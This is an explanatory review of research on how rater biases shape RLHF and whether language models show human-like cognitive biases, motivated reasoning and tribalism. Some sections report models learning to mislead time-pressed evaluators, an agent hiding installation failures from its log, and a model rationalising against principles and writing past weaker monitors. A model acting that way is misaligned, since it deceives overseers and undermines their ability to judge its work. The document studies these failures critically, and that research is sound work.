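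Training widens this difference. If a policy starts by giving each answer half the time, training it at $\beta = 4$ on the coin-tossers' ratings raises the share of correct answers to 93%, because noise weakens the reward for being right but doesn't reverse it. Training it on ratings that follow confidence lowers the share to 42%, and heavier training would lower it further. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters what raters do when they aren't checking.

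Judging answers by their appearance has some basis, since longer answers often contain more and people who write fluently about a subject often know something about it. But a policy can learn to sound more confident without learning anything else, and confidence then stops being a useful sign of quality.

### Confidence and length

The clearest early experiment on confidence is by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to make some answers assertive and others cautious. Online workers then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the results for factual errors were:

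| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported the fewest errors in the answers that contained the most errors. The cautious answers were more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' percentages come from only about 60 answers for each instruction, while the workers' figures come from a larger sample. The researchers also concede that they weren't strictly unbiased judges.

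The workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60p for each pair of answers and typically made over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes a pair. In that time they had to read both answers and check each for seven kinds of error.

The workers weren't ignoring the task, though. In a companion experiment, the researchers included answers to a different prompt, and workers scored these lower more than 97% of the time. They also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, even though an irrelevant answer can be accurate. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed a first impression and let it influence their other ratings. A test like this can identify people who aren't reading the answers, but not those who read them without checking them.

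A separate group gave each answer a single score for quality. Refusals lowered the score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Better answers may also sound more assertive, so this doesn't establish that confidence raised the scores. At the same level of quality, Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command, which its developer had tuned on preference scores by a different method. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases confidence more than quality. However, the two models differed in other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command.

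Unlike the cues that misled the workers, technical vocabulary was a slightly useful sign of accuracy. The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language than in those written in simple language (18.6% against 25.0%).

The evidence on length is mixed. Workers preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Singhal and others trained a model on a reward learnt from votes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and the model's answers became longer and worse. Hosking and colleagues mention another 2023 study, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers who ran it attributed this preference partly to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

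More recently, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argued in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often have no settled opinion on a question of values and make one up on the spot from whatever cues are available. In two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency tended in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But those raters may also differ from the others in what they find harmful, so removing them could discard a point of view along with careless answers.

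### What people miss in three minutes

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a system's mistakes harder for people to see. They recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who could program in Python. Together they spent about 150 hours judging answers from models before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which.

The readers saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. The programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

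For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward learnt from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and another on a reward learnt from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

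| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

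The models became barely more accurate, so nearly all of the extra approval was unearned. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing. Evaluators put in no less effort, since the readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). The readers also became more likely to accept wrong answers with complete confidence. When models trained on true correctness were wrong, they misled people far less often.

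In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the three settings, they failed to replicate the result. They don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

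So the table is poor evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads raters, but better evidence about how accurate the evaluators were to begin with. Even before RLHF, capable people with money at stake misjudged 31% to 43% of the answers under these time limits, and that error rate doesn't depend on whether the later training was realistic.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

A reader with three minutes for a long passage judges an answer after seeing only some of what bears on it. Someone who rates an AI agent's work may be in a similar position, because the agent does much of it out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does under these conditions. The rater in their model has no bias towards confidence or length. She sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever option seems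 better on average, with the usual Bradley-Terry noise. The reward that RLHF learns from her is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big],$$

where $s$ is everything that happened, $O(s)$ is the part she saw, $B$ is her belief about what could have led to it, and $G$ is the true value. Training therefore favours the policy that looks best to her, which may not be the best one.

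Lang and colleagues name two ways the policy can go wrong, usually by comparison with the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better to the rater than the comparison policy does, and she overestimates it by more on average. In overjustification, she underestimates the policy by less on average, but its true value is lower. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

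The following examples use their set-up with specific numbers. An agent has to install two programs, and the rater sees only its log. The first program is worth 1 point. The second installs successfully half the time, adding 10 points if it does and subtracting 5 if it fails. The agent can also leave a failure out of the log, and the rater would subtract 6 points for a hidden failure instead of 5. If the log contains only the first program, she can't tell whether the agent stopped there (a total of 1) or hid a failure (a total of −5). She thinks these are equally likely, so she values the log at their average, −2.

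| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs both, shows failures | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs both, hides failures | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the first | 1 | −2 |

Training favours hiding failures, even though the rater dislikes it and half suspects it. This is deceptive inflation, because she overestimates the agent's work by 1.5 points on average when she would have judged the open installation correctly. The incentive to hide failures disappears if she thinks that more than five in six silent logs conceal one.

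Suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the second program now adds 5 points if it works and subtracts 1 if it fails, again with even odds. Failures always appear in the log, but successes appear only if the agent produces a detailed log. Reading the detailed log subtracts 1 point for the rater if the installation succeeds and nothing extra if it fails. If the log shows only the first program, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the second is installed too, so she values the log at 1.5.

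| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs both, ordinary log | 3 | 0.75 |
| Installs both, detailed log | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stops after the first | 1 | 1.5 |

Training now favours the detailed log. The rater no longer underestimates the work, but she loses half a point of value to proof she would rather not have read. Lang and colleagues compare this problem, overjustification, to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting accounting for last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

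A more trusting rater wouldn't solve the problem, because the ordinary log wouldn't look best at any level of trust. If she thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the second program is installed, stopping after the first program looks best to her, and the agent gets credit for work it never attempted.

Lang and colleagues also prove a general result for cases where the same events always produce the same observations. If the policy that RLHF favours is not truly the best, and the truly best policy is not the best by RLHF's standard, then the policy that RLHF favours must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They also ran small simulations of the two examples, which matched the predictions except in four cases in the second. These results support the mathematics but don't show how often real raters are in such a position.

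### Tiredness, strain and mood

A rater's judgement can also change during the day. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh. Two of the three showed a clear upward trend, and runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement between the labellers fell most steeply. We would expect this pattern if their attention had collapsed. But the study covered only three people labelling sentiment, and raters who compare two answers may tire differently.

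A judge's speed alone is a poor measure of care. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes seven people who each compared 60 pairs of stories, with median times ranging from 108 to 418 seconds a pair. The researchers kept the results of one very fast judge, a professional reader, after finding that those results didn't unusually skew the total. They couldn't rule out that noise contributed to the group's low agreement. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes assigning work according to mood and fatigue, but its experiments simulate both instead of measuring them in people.

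*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) is the fullest treatment of the subject, but it contains no data. It proposes a method and the hypothesis that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer answers that immediately acknowledge emotions and offer unconditional validation. Most of the evidence that such work is distressing comes from content moderation, and little comes from raters who compare answers.

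The paper's calculations show how training could amplify a small bias in ratings. Suppose 20% of ratings come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. An initially even preference would shift to 53% in favor of that answer, which gives a reward gap of about 0.12. At $\beta = 8$, training would multiply the odds of the validating answer by about 2.6. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call their parameter values illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

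Their method is to look for preferences that drift with time on the task, or that shift for many raters at once when working conditions change. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after researchers accounted for topic, instructions and model version. The direct test needs company records, since the available datasets rarely include raters' workloads, breaks or earlier assignments. They plan a pilot on three versions of one open model, but it would check only whether their measures of emotional style work. Developers usually test a reward model by comparing its predictions with ratings kept out of training. That test wouldn't reveal the problem if the same strained raters had supplied both those ratings and the training ratings.

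A tired rater can also paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. The label would look like any other, but it would record the chatbot's preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a similar risk when developers openly use a model as the judge, because the style it rates highly can pass to the next model without any human rater choosing it. The experiments with OLMo 3 make this plausible, since preference data that came mostly from machines made that model more sycophantic.

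### Which errors more raters would cure

Adding raters helps when each is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent. Wen and colleagues' programmers misjudged 31.3% of the programs a model wrote before RLHF. If nine such people voted independently on equally hard programs, the majority would be wrong about 12% of the time. But where the readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, the same vote would be wrong about 70% of the time. Voting corrects occasional slips, such as a misread line or a lapse late in a batch, but it increases errors when most people find the wrong answer more convincing.

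Fatigue can cause errors that are independent from one rater to the next or errors that many raters share. One tired rater makes little difference among hundreds, but if a contractor sets impossible quotas, everyone who works there may make similar mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, supply only as much information as about 48 independent raters. By the same formula, if each group works for one contractor, hiring another 1,000 raters through the same five contractors would raise this to about 49, while hiring them through five new contractors would raise it to about 96. If all ten contractors set the same quotas, the bias those quotas produce would remain.

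Adding raters may help less than changing the task, because new raters in the same hurry would rely on the same cues of confidence and length. Hosking and colleagues found that people's overall scores reflected an answer's errors more closely when they had just checked it for specific faults. If a hundred raters all consult the same chatbot, they supply little more than one opinion. More raters also wouldn't help where a log omits what they need to know, because Lang and colleagues' result holds even with unlimited comparisons.

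A developer could often give each rater more time for the same money by hiring fewer raters. This should help a rater who has only three minutes to read a long passage, but it won't prevent every error. In the summary-checking experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, people missed errors even with no time limit.

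## Do language models themselves reason in biased or motivated ways?

A system can please biased raters without sharing their biases, so the evidence on ratings doesn't show whether language models reason badly themselves. To find out, researchers have borrowed experiments from psychology. They usually ask a model two versions of a question that differ only in something that shouldn't affect the answer.

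### How to measure a bias in a model

The simplest example is anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tests large language models (LLMs) for it. In one example, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service, choosing a level from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The control version asks only for this choice. The treatment version is otherwise identical, but first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. If the model then chooses a higher level than in the control, the difference counts as anchoring.

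Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores tests of this kind with

$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1},$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ are the average option numbers the model picks in the control and the treatment, and $n$ is the number of options. The factor $k$ is 1 or −1, whichever makes a positive score mean a shift in the direction that people shift. If a model averages option 5 (40%) in the control and option 8 (70%) in the treatment, its score is 3/10, or 0.3. Malberg and colleagues usually divide by the larger of the two answers instead, so the scores from the two studies aren't on the same scale.

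Shifting an answer toward a number in the question can be reasonable. If your boss asks whether you intend to spend more than 87%, you might infer that 87% is a plausible amount. In the best-known human experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman avoided this problem by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people, so they could see that the number meant nothing. The numbers in the marketing test are also random, but the model has no way to know that from the prompt. Some of what the test counts as anchoring could therefore be a reasonable inference from the question.

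### What the large test sets found

Malberg and colleagues built 30,000 tests for 30 biases, set in 200 management scenarios, and ran them on 20 models. Most of the biases were in the same direction as in people. Anchoring averaged 0.39, and the framing effect, in which people respond differently to the same facts when the wording changes, averaged 0.41. Two biases were strongly in the opposite direction. One was status-quo bias, as the models tended to prefer a change while people tend to prefer leaving things as they are. Larger and more capable models weren't clearly less biased.

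The researchers also scored an imaginary model that picked options at random. Its average score was zero because its shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. But the average size of its shifts, ignoring direction, was 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the real models. A large shift on one test can therefore be noise, and the evidence for a bias comes from shifts that are consistently in the same direction.

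A bigger study, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models to scenarios written with psychologists. The scenarios covered eight biases, and the models' answers fitted the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations. However, the study classifies each answer as biased or not by its content alone, with no control version for comparison.

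That makes the percentages hard to interpret. One of the study's illustrations offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so taking the certain 100 counts as biased, though plenty of sensible people would take it. In another illustration, an electrician and a therapist are described, one in overalls and boots and the other in dress trousers and a shirt, and guessing that the one in dress trousers is the therapist counts as biased. But clothes are evidence of what someone does for a living, and a model that ignored them would be reasoning worse.

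The differences within the study are more informative than the overall figure. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, gave the biased answer about 1% of the time on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, and about 51% of the time on overattribution, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. Adding detail to the prompts reduced most biases but made overattribution worse. Because results vary this much from one bias to another, it doesn't make much sense to ask how biased a model is in general.

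### Does thinking longer help?

Psychologists often attribute biases like anchoring to fast, intuitive judgement, which slower thinking can correct. Kunda reports that time pressure makes several biases worse, which fits this view. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can control how much they write. If the models' biases worked like ours, more reasoning should reduce them.

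Kraishan tested whether reasoning makes models less biased, using 30 tests of six biases from Malberg and colleagues' set. The study compared reasoning models from four families with versions that answer directly. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the two versions were the same model with its reasoning switched on or off. The reasoning versions were slightly more biased in all four families, by 0.03 on average, but this difference is small enough to be chance. Within each model, bias also didn't reliably fall as the amount of reasoning rose.

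The models didn't think for long, though. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit was, and Claude never averaged more than 620. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, used about 1,600 and often exceeded the lowest limit. The experiment tested a few paragraphs of thinking about a management question, so it doesn't show what would happen if the models thought for many pages.

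Kraishan got more promising results by telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering. Anchoring fell on all five anchoring tests, even though restating the numbers meant repeating the anchor. With only five tests, the result falls just short of statistical significance, so it needs to be replicated.

Surprisingly, only one of the six biases, anchoring, went in the same direction as in humans. Four of the others went in the opposite direction in all seven models, though the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing. The framing result is hard to reconcile with the value of 0.41 that Malberg and colleagues found using the same set of tests. Kraishan used newer models and only five of the 1,000 framing tests, and either could explain the difference.

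Small models show a similar pattern with a cruder bias, favouring options because of their position in a list. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured this bias in four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, the bias was roughly three to fifteen times as large in three of the models. In the fourth, it changed direction and grew. The paper suggests that the written reasoning may rationalise a choice that position has already influenced.

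### Where the biases come from

The biases could come from pretraining, which produces the base model, from fine-tuning on example answers (instruction data), or from training on preferences. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of the first two stages by swapping instruction datasets between pretrained models, a method they call cross-tuning.

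The researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, which gave four combinations. Developers had originally fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. Training also depends on chance, through the order of the examples and the starting values of some parameters, so the researchers trained each combination three times with different random seeds. They then tested every model for 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' set.

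The two base models were useful to compare because fine-tuning had already pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge whether an argument is valid by whether its conclusion is believable. On tests with valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero, but after their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32. If the instruction data had caused this difference, swapping the data should have reversed the directions, but most models built on T5 stayed positive and most built on OLMo stayed negative.

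To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point, which they call a bias vector, in a 32-dimensional space where models with similar biases are close together. They then grouped the models in different ways and checked which grouping put similar models together. The silhouette score in the last column runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the groups are tight and well separated.

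| How the models are grouped | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |
| By instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| By base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |

Grouping by base model worked best. It did slightly better on some measures than an algorithm that searched for the best two groups but was given no information about the models' training. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in models that others had built from Llama 2 and Mistral, and they conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. Random seeds somewhat affected individual scores but mostly left the overall pattern intact.

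The effect is real but not large. Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, compared with about 4% for models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score was also low, at 0.104 on a scale that goes up to 1, so most of the variation between these models comes from something other than the base.

The base models barely showed belief bias until they were fine-tuned. Itzhak and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning then brings out. This is compatible with their finding that the choice of base model predicts which biases appear after fine-tuning, but they didn't observe the latent bias directly.

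OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from those of the training text. The researchers say that pretraining one model on several different collections of text would be a cleaner test, but they considered it too expensive. Still, if human writing were enough to give a model human belief bias, we would expect both models to have it, since both were trained on large amounts of human writing, but one of them leaned the other way.

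The models are small and old by the standards of 2026. The researchers also fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their main experiment stopped before any training on preferences, so it doesn't show how much human ratings add to these biases. Yang and colleagues' comparison of training stages suggested that human ratings may add fairly little to sycophancy in some open models, but nobody has made the same comparison for anchoring or framing.

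### Experiments on motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is harder to test for in a model than anchoring or framing because, at least in people, it requires wanting something. The most direct test is to repeat the human experiments with models.

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat four studies of political opinion, which had 8,558 human participants in total. In one study, people read a summary of an American energy law and said how much they supported it. Those who had been told they would later have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position, but those who expected to justify their opinion of the law didn't. The other studies covered subjects such as fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts.

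The researchers gave the same material to ten models and checked whether the models' average opinions rose and fell across the conditions as people's had. On their measure, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, only three of the 22 results were above 0.35, and the highest was 0.53. Asking some of the models to explain their answers didn't produce a human pattern either.

This is decent evidence that the cues that trigger motivated reasoning in people don't automatically trigger it in models, but it has two limits. First, many of the models often gave no opinion, and only three of the ten answered enough questions to be included in all four studies. Second, the human experiments work by reminding people of a loyalty they already have. Asking a model to justify its party doesn't do this if the model has no party.

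People's support for a policy closely followed how strong they found the arguments on each side, and the models' support did so less closely. Pate and colleagues treat this as a weakness in the models. But people who already like a policy tend to find the arguments for it stronger, so part of the human consistency may be motivated reasoning, and the comparison could make the models look worse than they are.

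In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Saloni Dash and three colleagues report that models showed this bias when told to answer as people with particular political or social identities. They had eight models judge whether headlines were true and evaluate scientific evidence, two tasks from research on people. In one of their four studies, Pate and colleagues also gave some models a set of demographic descriptions, but still didn't get the human pattern. The two teams used different tasks and descriptions, so the effect may depend on the details of the role.

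Even where the effect appears, the bias may belong to the assigned role rather than to the model. An actor who dismisses good evidence while playing a stubborn partisan shows that he knows how such people behave. A model trained on millions of political arguments could likewise imitate a partisan, and stop as soon as the role ends. The result does show that models have learned the pattern, most likely from human writing, and can reproduce it on request, but not that they reason this way when nobody has given them a role.

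Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced something closer to real motivated reasoning without giving the model a role. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to prefer one kind of answer while writing out its reasoning. In one setting, they rewarded it for recommending a smaller payoff now over a larger one later. Other versions learnt to prefer the larger, later payoff, to prefer the safe option, to prefer the risky option, or to comply with harmful requests. After each round of training, the researchers gave the model written principles that contradicted the rewarded behaviour and told it to work through them.

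As training went on, the models followed the principles less. They distorted the principles to fit the answer that training had rewarded, and rarely said that they were ignoring them. One model argued against waiting for a larger payoff by saying "I may not even need it in a year". Another decided that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

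To measure this, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, read each response and score the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The scores rose steadily over training in all five settings. To check the model's scores, one of the researchers scored 50 responses by hand. The two sets of scores matched exactly in 27 cases and differed by at most one point in 46, which is good agreement for such a difficult judgement. But all 50 responses came from one round of one setting, and the human rater had helped design the study. Howe and Carroll also ran each experiment only once.

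The main experiment's prompt made rationalisation more likely, because it asked the model to say what it thought the right answer was before it considered the principles. When Howe and Carroll only told the models to follow the principles, the models did so more often, but in most settings they still followed them less as training went on. Strained justifications like these can also lead a weaker automated monitor to approve an answer it would otherwise have flagged.

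### Motive, or habit and a good story?

Howe and Carroll take their definition of motivated reasoning from Kunda, and the model outputs fit it. But the people Kunda described wanted something, and it is much less clear that a model trained to say "take the money now" wants the money, or even wants to say so.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't need a motive, is that training selects one-sided arguments because they tend to lead to the rewarded conclusion. In the settings about money and risk, the reward depended on the final recommendation, apart from a penalty for bad formatting, but the training method acts on whole responses, including the reasoning. Suppose half of a model's responses argue for taking the money now and half argue for waiting, and that the recommendation follows the argument nine times out of ten. If training keeps only the responses that recommend taking the money now,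 90% of them will argue for it.

The trained model then has a strong tendency to give one answer and an instruction to discuss principles that favour the other. Text that does both will usually be a rationalisation, and human writing contains plenty of those to learn from. On this account, training rewards the bias itself, and the model copies only the style of excuse from people. This would also explain why the models trained towards the safe option and those trained towards the risky option each justified the option they had been trained to choose.

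That account leaves open whether the reasoning affects the model's answer. The model might settle on an answer first and then write reasoning to fit it, or the slanted reasoning might lead it to the answer. Howe and Carroll point out that these are separate failings. Reasoning can accurately record a biased process, or it can look fair and have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

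Looking inside the model helps to tell them apart. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) did this with three small open models in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. Some hints quoted an expert. Others were hidden in the question's formatting or presented as an answer the model had supposedly already given. They called a response motivated if the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was there. They set aside responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint, then tested whether they could identify the motivated ones among the rest from the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text.

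Even before the model began writing its reasoning, the researchers could predict to some extent whether it would switch to the hinted option. Given one response in which the model was about to switch and one in which it wasn't, their detector identified which was which 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one of the models, a second detector could identify which option an expert had recommended. It was almost always right at the start and end of the reasoning, but close to guessing in the middle. The model seems to have stopped using the hint while it wrote its reasoning, then used it again for the answer.

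This makes it more likely that the model sometimes chooses an answer first and produces the reasoning afterwards, but a score of 65% to 82% is not conclusive. The detector could also be picking up something more ordinary, such as the model's uncertainty about the question. An uncertain model is more likely to follow a hint, so its behaviour would be predictable even if it hadn't yet chosen an answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features the detector relies on or whether those features cause the behaviour.

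It is also a stretch to call the behaviour motivated, since an unsure model has good reason to take an expert's suggestion. The real fault is that the model's written reasoning doesn't mention the expert. The hints worked least well on algebra problems and best on common-sense questions, which fits both motivated reasoning and reasonable deference to an expert. Kunda would predict a weaker effect in algebra because it leaves less room to rationalise, but the models may also have been more confident of their working there.

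*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) makes the most serious case that models have something like motives. The researchers asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models gave stable answers when asked again, rating coding tasks high and counting to a billion low. When later offered a choice between two tasks, they tended to pick the one they had rated higher. Higher ratings also correlated with better work (about 0.33 to 0.41), though another language model judged the quality.

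Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they had motivation, but make no claim about inner experience. That caution is right, because a model that had learnt from human writing that counting to a billion is dull would give the same ratings. Telling a model that it would earn $1,000 raised its reported motivation, although it couldn't spend the money. This looks more like knowledge of how people respond to money than a wish for it. Encouragement didn't consistently improve the models' work, but telling them that a task was pointless made it worse.

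A stronger test would check whether motives also affect how a model searches for evidence, since none of these experiments let a model search. In Kunda's introversion study, the motive affected which evidence people found as well as what they said about it. Researchers could give a trained model a large file of evidence and a search tool, then see whether it looks harder for material that supports the rewarded conclusion and stops sooner when it finds some. A mere habit of giving one answer wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

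Whether a system has a motive or only a habit that it rationalizes may not matter much to someone relying on it in a single case, because the advice is equally bad. The difference matters more for predicting what the system will do in a new situation. A habit may not appear when the question looks different, whereas a system with a motive would find another way to reach the same conclusion.

### When a human-looking error isn't a human one

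When a model that learnt from people makes the same mistake they do, inheritance is often a reasonable guess, but researchers who test for these biases are cautious about assuming it. *CogBias* (2026) warns that the term describes behaviour that resembles human bias but has different causes. Human shortcuts come from evolution and limited resources, while a model's come from statistical patterns in its training data. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adds other possible causes, including the model's architecture, reinforcement learning, the structure of the prompt and the way the software picks each word.

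*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes earlier work on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in which many of the wrong answers on classic bias tests weren't the mistakes people make. Some were arithmetic errors, and in others the reasoning was correct but the answer didn't follow from it. A test that only counts wrong answers would treat these as human-like bias. The same paper mentions another study in which errors fell as OpenAI's models grew, until GPT-4 got more than 90% right. But famous tests appear all over the web, so a later model may have seen the answers.

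The reversed biases are the strongest evidence against the view that models just copy people, because a model that had absorbed people's response to framing should be swayed in the same direction. Perhaps the newer models were trained on so much writing about the framing effect that they overcorrect for it. Human writing would still be influencing them, but the influence would come from psychologists describing the error rather than from people making it.

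Good evidence of inheritance would come from changing the human data and seeing the bias change with it. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with happy and sad faces came closer to this than the large test sets do, because they knew exactly which human judgements the network had learnt from. There is no comparable evidence yet about anchoring in commercial chatbots, because nobody has trained two otherwise identical ones on different human writing.

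The way models handle long inputs resembles human memory, but the resemblance can be misleading. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document was near the beginning or the end, and worse when it was in the middle. People similarly recall the first and last items on a list best, but this similarity does not show that the models' attention wandered as ours would.

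But the usual explanations for people don't apply to models. People remember the first items because they have had longer to rehearse them, and the last ones because they are still in short-term memory. A model doesn't rehearse, and the whole input stays available to it until it answers. It also doesn't tire as Mackworth's volunteers did, so it will do about as well on the same documents the thousandth time as it did the first.

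Language models likely favor the beginning and end of a text partly for reasons that have little to do with human attention. In most models, each word can draw only on the words before it, so the opening feeds into the processing of everything that follows, while the middle feeds into less. The end has an advantage because the most recent words in ordinary text are usually the best guide to the next one, and pretraining rewards a model for relying on them.

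Another possibility is that models picked up the pattern from how people arrange their writing rather than how they read, which would count as inheritance of a sort. People tend to put what matters at the beginning and end, so a model trained on millions of reports and articles could have learnt to rely more on those parts. An experiment could separate these explanations by training a model on documents with the important sentences scattered at random. If the model still did worse with information in the middle, its architecture would be the more likely cause.

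## Do systems trained on human choices pick up tribalism?

A language model has no party or nation of its own, but it could pick up tribalism from the people whose writing it learns from, or from the raters whose choices shape it afterwards, because those people do belong to groups. Social media feeds could pick it up from their users, because the feeds learn mainly from what people click, share and linger over, and people often do those things out of loyalty or anger.

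### "We are" and "they are"

Language models can imitate a partisan when prompted to. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested whether models also favour "us" over "them" when neither group is identified. They had each of 77 models write about 1,000 sentences beginning with "We are" and about 1,000 beginning with "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers did the same with sentences written by people, taken from web collections that developers commonly use for training.

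| Who wrote the sentences | Extra odds of a positive sentence after "We are" | Extra odds of a negative sentence after "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| People, on the web | 68% | 70% |
| 56 models that could simply continue the phrase | 93% | 115% |
| Three older model families | 86% | 83% |
| The same families after training on partisan tweets | 361% | 550% |
| Chatbots, in real conversations | 80% | 57% |
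| Users, in the same conversations | 86% | 158% |

The second row means that if 40% of a model's "they" sentences were positive, about 56% of its "we" sentences would be. Roughly three-quarters of the 56 models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average on each measure.

The test is a crude measure of tribalism. Many of the web's "we are" sentences probably come from companies describing themselves, and "they are" can refer to objects, such as shoes. The human sentences have the same problems, so the test is still a reasonable check on whether models pick up patterns from their training text.

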